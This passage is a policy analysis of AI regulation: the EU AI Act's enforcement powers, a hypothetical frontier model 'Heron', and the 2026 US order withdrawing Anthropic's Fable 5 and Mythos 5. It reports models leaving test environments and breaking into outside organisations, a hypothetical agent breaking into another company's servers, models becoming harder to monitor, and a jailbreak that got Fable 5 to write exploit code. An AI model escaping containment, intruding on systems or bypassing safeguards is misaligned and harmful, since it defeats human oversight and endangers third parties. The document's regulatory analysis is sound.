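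Those areas include most of what California, New York and Illinois require. The word "new" might exempt laws already passed, but the sponsors' goal of uniform national standards suggests a broader aim. The bill would itself regulate developers by requiring risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

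On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, under which a state law survives if it is more protective than the federal one. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. Other comparisons would be harder. New York requires faster reporting than California but has no whistleblower protection, so the result could depend on whether someone compares whole laws or individual clauses. Broadband Breakfast also asks who would decide.

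Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though not an end to the patchwork of state laws. A Democratic Congress is more likely to set minimum requirements that states can exceed than to limit what states can require, but President Trump could veto such a bill. The RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January unless a court intervenes first.

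## The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to make a developer restrict a frontier model or withdraw it from the EU market, which California and New York cannot do. But a developer does not need the Commission's permission to launch a model, and decides for itself beforehand whether the model is safe enough.

### The act and the code

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Article 53 requires these developers to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to test the models, including by attacking them, to assess and reduce the risks,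 to report serious incidents and to protect the models from theft. These risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. A developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is about as capable as the largest ones, which could include a powerful distilled model. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

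Article 55 is short and names no specific tests. The details are in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. The Code was published on 10 July 2025 and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the act either way. Signatories can show compliance by following the code, while other developers have to show it some other way. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Commission has promised to trust signatories more and to send other developers more requests for information. The Commission can fine a company for breaching the act but not for breaching the code as such, though a signatory that ignored the code would lose its easiest way to show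 compliance.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter in 2025 and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the act. In May 2026 it was still the most prominent developer that had not signed. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no large Chinese developer.

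### Heron under the safety chapter

Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Heron's training would pass 10^25 operations on day 6, but its developer would know this before training began, so the notice would be due by about day 14. If the developer had signed the code, it would then follow these steps:

| Day | Step | What the AI Office receives | What the public receives |
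|---|---|---|---|
| By day 14 | Notice that Heron will exceed the threshold | The notice | Heron's name, on a list that the Commission must publish |
| By day 42 | Safety framework | The full text, within five working days | A summary, if needed |
| Days 1 to 220 | Tests during development and a full risk assessment before launch | Records, on request | Nothing |
| By day 155 | First report on the break-in, if the duty applies | The report | Nothing |
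| Day 221 | Launch | The full model report, or an interim one with the rest by about day 242 | A summary of the model report, if needed, and a summary of the training data |

The developer must define risk levels in the framework and choose when to run tests during training. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It must also bring in independent outside evaluators before launch, unless it can't find qualified ones or the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed.

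The company then decides whether to proceed. According to a comparison of company policies from 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, signatories base decisions about development, release and use on whether they consider the systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, the company must either hold the model back or reduce the risks and assess them again.

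Much depends on who makes this decision. Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, the company's leadership could reject its safety advisers' recommendations, although a board committee could reverse that decision. xAI did not explain how it decided whether to deploy a model, and argued that a model's benefits might outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark.

Suppose the safeguards that stop Heron from helping a novice make a dangerous virus fail one time in five. If the developer's framework allows a failure rate of only one in a hundred, the developer would have to improve the safeguards before day 221. But if the framework requires only "appropriate" safeguards, the developer could launch and defend that choice in its model report, which the AI Office would see. In that report, the developer must describe Heron, its risk assessment and its safeguards, explain why it went ahead, and attach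 any reports from outside evaluators.

California's SB 53 gives the state only summaries of risk assessments, whereas the EU's AI Office receives the framework and the model report in full. Signatories must also keep their supporting records for at least ten years. The European public gets less, because signatories have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive details. Europeans can also read what the same companies publish under Californian law.

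Article 55 requires incidents to be reported "without undue delay", as quoted in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm network act legal. The code sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. In July 2025 only China and the EU required such reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

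### What the Commission can order

The Commission exercises its powers through the AI Office.

| Article | Power | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | To check whether any developer of a general-purpose model complies |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, if necessary with access to its source code | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
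| 93 | Require compliance or risk reduction, or require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | If necessary and appropriate, for example after an evaluation has raised serious concerns |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | For an intentional or negligent breach |

The act calls the first three powers "requests", but they work as orders because the Commission can fine a company that ignores one. Article 101 applies the full maximum of 3% of turnover to withholding information or access, though Christoph gives a lower maximum for those breaches, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million.

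Before using Article 92 or 93, the Commission can open a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, in which companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their conduct.

The fines are large enough to affect launch decisions. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is $600 million, 600 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. In the earlier example, a promised safety test delayed a launch by a week and cost the company about $19 million in revenue. A one in ten chance of the maximum EU fine would cost this company $60 million on average, so skipping the test would no longer save money. One in ten is a generous assumption, because regulators seldom impose the maximum for a first offence.

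These powers go well beyond disclosure. If the AI Office finds the safeguards described in Heron's model report inadequate, it can run its own tests on Heron, require better filters and, as a last resort, require the company to take Heron off the market. California's Attorney General could seek only a fine under SB 53. The Commission does not need a court's approval first, although the company can challenge its decision in the EU's courts.

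The AI Office does not approve models before launch. Heron's developer can submit its report on day 221 and launch the same day without waiting for a reply. Silence from officials does not mean they consider Heron safe. A chatbot in China stays offline while officials decide, so the company bears the burden of any delay, whereas in the EU it stays online and the public bears the risk in the meantime.

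Withdrawal also has a practical weakness. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a company can say it has fixed the problem or replaced the model. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that Pandit wants regulators to specify which safeguards they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company solves a safety problem. After a testing accident, this would probably be more useful than a recall.

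### Open weights

Putting a model's weights online for download counts as placing the model on the market. The act waives the duties to keep technical documentation and inform companies that build on the model if it has a free and open-source licence, unless it poses systemic risk. A Chinese company that publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk therefore has the same duties as OpenAI, though the Commission might struggle to collect a fine from a company with little business in Europe.

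The code requires safeguards that suit how the company releases the model and that withstand attempts to remove them, for example by retraining. This standard is demanding for open-weight models. Once a company publishes the weights, the code no longer requires it to protect them from theft.

A withdrawal order would be much less effective once Heron's weights were public on day 300, so the AI Office would have 79 days after the launch to spot a danger and act on it. If the developer published the weights at launch, the office would have no time to do this, and the full model report could arrive three weeks after the weights had spread.

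The rules also impose little on people who modify an open model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they normally take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which for Heron would be about 5.3 × 10^25 operations. Removing Heron's safeguards would take a tiny fraction of that, so whoever did it would not have to assess the risks or report to the AI Office. The threshold spares the many small companies that adapt models for harmless purposes, but GLM-5.3 has shown how much fine-tuning can add to a model's hacking ability.

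### Models in testing and internal use

The Commission told Soares that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main pre-training run. This is consistent with Article 55, which includes risks from a model's development, but harder to reconcile with Article 2, which excludes research, testing and development before a model enters the market.

The act's preamble can support either side on whether the act covers models used only inside a company. It exempts a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the next sentence, models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. The preamble also excludes models that a company uses solely for research and prototyping before they reach the market.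 Courts use a preamble to interpret a law, but it does not create duties by itself.

The Commission's case would be fairly strong for Heron, because the developer eventually launches it and has to account for its development in the model report. Between days 101 and 220, it would depend partly on what staff did with Heron. If engineers used it to write essential code for a commercial product, the exemption for internal processes might not apply. The Commission's case would be weakest for a research model the company never intended to release, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

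The Commission's powers over such models are just as uncertain. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on this, because the act regulates products and depends on concepts such as "placing on the market". Even if the Commission is right about the scope of the duties, it can't withdraw a model that nobody outside the company can use. An order to reduce the risk would be more useful, if the law allows one.

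### From dialogue to formal requests

In the first year after the duties applied, the AI Office could only ask for cooperation. It held "technical compliance dialogues", in which developers explain how they assess and reduce risks. *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (Landauro, 2026) reported in May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a model. The Commission had met Anthropic four or five times but had not yet discussed access.

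The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes the dialogues as a "first tool of choice" that would continue and perhaps intensify. The office planned no sudden change of approach in August and would turn to formal powers where the dialogues were not enough.

On 24 August, three weeks after its new powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Companies had to explain how they secured their models, allowed independent testing and monitored the models after launch. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers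 of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative until then.

The next requests concerned particular accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed in the summer that their models had broken into outside organisations during tests, and EU officials said both companies had briefed the Commission before going public, according to Euronext. In October the office demanded more information because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites a Euronews report. By late November, the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The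 EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Treating them that way would directly test the act's research exemption. Lawyers had already disagreed in October about whether the act covered these cases (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

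There is no public sign that the Commission has used Article 92 to evaluate a model, required a company to restrict or withdraw one, or fined anyone under these rules.

An episode involving OpenAI makes the dialogues look inadequate. In May, OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI may not have had to file one, because the act is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

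### Staff, speed and political will

The unit that holds the new powers had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one person for each company that received a request in August. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Recent amendments to the AI Act have given the office more work, including supervising AI products whose maker also developed the underlying model.

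The office can call on the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who can alert it to systemic risks, and can appoint some of them to evaluate a model. It has also opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on others' models. The Commission enforces these rules itself, which avoids a problem that has slowed the EU's data protection law, where enforcement depends on regulators in 27 countries. But the panel's experts work part-time and do not replace permanent staff, and Christoph notes that few people anywhere are qualified to evaluate frontier models independently.

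More staff would also let the office check what companies tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about training compute and test results. Verification matters even at the first step, because the Commission relies mainly on developers to report that a model has crossed the threshold.

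Speed may be a bigger problem than staffing. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened a formal case against X within months of the rules taking effect, but did not fine the company until two years later, in December 2025. A frontier model can be out of date within months, so an investigation that long could end after the model had left the market or its weights had spread around the world. Christoph thinks the early cases were still useful, because other platforms took compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission act.

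The Commission insists that it is willing to act. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told developers on 11 September to "get their house in order" and added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the act for the European Parliament, agrees that the powers exist but told Soares that the office needs political backing, resources and expertise to use them immediately.

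Starting with questions is reasonable, because a hasty order based on weak evidence could fail in court and damage the office's authority. The powers may also have some effect before anyone uses them. OpenAI offered access to a model in May, when the Commission could not yet demand it. But the missing RubyGems report suggests that voluntary cooperation is not enough, and the Commission took from July to October to send OpenAI a formal request about an accident the company had already admitted.

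## The US order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, about seven weeks before the European Commission gained the power to order a model off the market, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models. The Commerce Department acted three days after launch. It relied on export controls, which limit what American companies may supply to foreigners, rather than on an AI safety law.

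### Nineteen days offline

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block dangerous requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use AI to defend software against attack.

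Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Americans could legally have continued using the models, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for every customer.

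| Date | Event | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch | Open to the public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce's order | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Second letter from Commerce | No customers | More than 100 US companies and agencies |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | No customers | The same US organisations |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | Open to the public worldwide | The same US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

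Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed online throughout. Customers lost access to Anthropic's most capable models but could still use others, such as Claude Opus 4.8.

### The legal power

Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, an unpublished notice to a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The Anthropic letter was unprecedented in breadth because it applied to every foreign national anywhere.

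Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

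Both grounds were open to challenge. Users of a hosted service never receive the model, and in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had treated remote access to software as outside export controls if no technology or source code changed hands. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks that power now. The regulation on military intelligence is also an odd basis for restricting a user in Canada. One Anthropic customer with employees there sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's authority. Commerce lifted the controls before the end of the month, so the court may never rule on that question.

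In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

The order went further than the American state laws in that it also applied inside the company. If its reading of the law is right, Commerce could have sent Heron's developer a similar letter on day 101, when staff began using the model, barring the company's foreign engineers from using it. But American staff could have continued, and an agent working for one of them could still have broken into another company's servers on day 150. Export controls depend on who has access to a model, which matters for espionage but has little to do with whether the model behaves safely.

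### The reason for the order and the repair

The government did not publish its reasons. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards. Their technique led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and much weaker model. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 took almost nothing away from attackers, who could get the same help from other models.

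Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and its tests covered only what was in Amazon's report. Officials may have feared that the same technique would unlock more of the underlying model's capabilities, but they have not published evidence that it did. Anthropic describes that model as better at hacking than all but the most skilled human experts. The jailbreak also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to selected partners.

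To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless coding requests, which it passes to Opus 4.8. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong. That assessment makes it harder to see why the old safeguards justified a withdrawal.

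Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Neither side has published the terms on which Commerce lifted the controls, so some of these promises may have been conditions and others voluntary. Anthropic had good reason to make them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the company was preparing to go public and that investors would worry that the government could switch off its models at any time.

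### Early access before release

Ten days before the withdrawal order, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a gentler procedure. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and officials can help choose those partners.

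An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The period ends when the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before the public launch. If the developer planned to give Heron to partners on day 200 and to everyone on day 221, the government could start testing on day 170, still 20 days after the break-in.

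The scheme is voluntary, and the executive order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. An article in Just Security argues that the president could not have created a licensing system through the order, because it relies on no statute that would permit one. The letter to Anthropic soon showed that officials could use another statute to stop a particular model.

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that the first group had 20 partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

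OpenAI described the limited release as part of its cooperation with the government but said this process should not become "the long-term default". It released GPT-5.6 more widely in July. That month, *CNBC* reported that the administration had begun to dictate which organisations could use the newest models, a decision the companies had previously made themselves. A White House official replied that the government does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

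### Whether this amounts to licensing

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". Critics with different politics agree. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, describes the scheme as voluntary "in name only", and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls it involuntary preapproval.

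If Altman's memo was accurate, GPT-5.6's first weeks fit Guha and colleagues' definition of licensing well, because officials were deciding on individual customers. The Anthropic letter imposed an actual licence requirement, but only after launch, whereas under most licensing systems a company knows beforehand that it needs permission.

It is less clear whether the regular voluntary scheme amounts to licensing. It does if a company that declines to take part can expect to be stopped, but no developer is known to have tested this by refusing early access and launching anyway. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI called its own case voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after the government had shown that it could order models withdrawn. Bove also cites a *Politico* report that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. If those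 requests came before the order, OpenAI had seen a competitor refuse a request and then be ordered to comply.

China's filing also works as de facto licensing, so the two countries' procedures can be compared directly.

| | China's filing | US order to Anthropic | US early-access scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| When officials act | Before public launch | Three days after launch | Up to 30 days before partners get the model |
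| Written criteria | Public standard with pass marks, but officials' own questions are secret | None published | Classified test and unpublished framework |
| Published results | List of accepted services, without scores or refusals | No test results from the government | No public list |
| Appeal | Usually no formal refusal to challenge | Possible in court | No formal decision to challenge if the company agrees |
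| Risks examined | Mostly political and social content | Hacking | Hacking |

China does better on written criteria. A company in Shanghai can look up the pass marks its chatbot must meet, while an American developer can't find out what level of hacking ability makes a model "covered". There may be a good reason to keep the test itself secret, because companies could otherwise train their models to score just below the threshold, but secrecy about the procedure is harder to justify.

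The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner still listed these as open questions: which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters in practice because Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

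American companies have a better chance of appealing than Chinese ones because a court can overturn a government order, but in practice this may not help much. Anthropic disputed the order but complied with it, changed its safeguards, let officials test them and had its model back in 19 days. A lawsuit could have taken months. A Chinese company whose chatbot gives the wrong answers similarly has to fix it and have it retested.

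The American scheme examines a risk that could plausibly cause a catastrophe, while China's filing mostly does not examine such risks. But the executive order's test covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at finding software flaws would not be a covered frontier model. Neither country's procedure does much to address published weights. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the August framework excludes open models, although some of the strongest ones come from Chinese companies that would have little reason to volunteer.

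The Commerce Department could make its export controls more predictable without a new law. Mayer Brown suggests that the department publish technical criteria for the models it is concerned about, using a category that export rules already reserve for new technologies. Developers would then know in advance when they needed a licence, but the dispute over remote access would remain.

### A statutory power to stop models

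Anthropic objected to how the government stopped its models, but argued in its statement on the day of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe launches through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". In *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Transformer agrees with much of this and calls the order the worst kind of licensing because officials acted after launch and without agreed thresholds.

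Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued for stronger rules two days earlier. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted mandatory tests for hacking, help with biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed independent evaluators and regular risk reports, and said federal law should override state law only on the safety matters that the federal law covered.

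In September, Amodei called for slower development, and in November he outlined possible legislation. The law described in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause, arguing that it is infeasible and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

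The waiting period covers a stage that launch rules miss. If Heron was much stronger than its predecessor and the wait began when testing ended on day 100, Heron could not have helped build its successor until between day 160 and day 190. The wait would not by itself have prevented the break-in on day 150, because staff could still use Heron for other work. But the company and the government would have learned of the break-in before Heron started work on a more capable model, and the government could then have blocked that model's training.

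Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan voluntarily. It works with embedded evaluators and has postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more, to strengthen its security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). The delay puts Anthropic at a disadvantage in a close race, so it is some evidence of sincerity. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can end it at any time, which it could not do under a legal requirement.

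*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan has been poorly received outside the company. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes regulation to suit itself. Anthropic could gain from such rules because it can afford auditors and embedded evaluators more easily than a start-up can, and slower AI development might protect its lead.

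This charge applies less well to the waiting period, which would fall hardest on companies whose new models are much stronger than their old ones, likely including Anthropic. Competitors that are behind could use the time to catch up. Congress could also spare start-ups by applying the rules only to the largest developers. Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed Amodei's September proposal, which is evidence that it would not benefit Anthropic alone, but it could still benefit all the large companies.

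Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is also suspicious of Amodei's role but draws a different conclusion. He agrees that competition between barely regulated companies is dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself, particularly when Anthropic is winning the race. This is an argument for giving the decisions to someone independent of the companies. Amodei's plan would partly do this, since the government could block training, but much would depend on who wrote the tests.

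The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, is more worried about the government than about the companies. It argues that any power to approve models will become a political tool, and that voluntary testing at CAISI already gives officials time to respond to new dangers. The treatment of Anthropic supports the claim about political use. The Pentagon had already designated the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Just Security notes speculation that the June order singled it out because of that dispute. No one has shown that this was the motive, but the government's silence makes it hard to rule out.

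The same episode weakens the argument against a statute, because officials stopped the models without one. A good statute could limit their discretion by requiring them to publish criteria, give reasons and defend the decision quickly before a judge. Anthropic has proposed measures that could help, including scoring a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored low on at least the amount of ability added.

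Another objection is that a 90-day delay could help Chinese competitors. Epoch AI estimates the lead over downloadable models at about four months, and American companies could lose most of that lead during the delay if Chinese developers kept up their pace. The actual loss should be smaller, because companies could still sell the new model and their staff could continue research without using it. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls and seek an agreement on AI safety with China. The two governments have taken a first step with a hotline for reporting incidents.

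Congress would also have to decide what to do with the power Commerce used in June. If a new law left that power unchanged, officials who found the new procedure too slow could still send a company a private letter.
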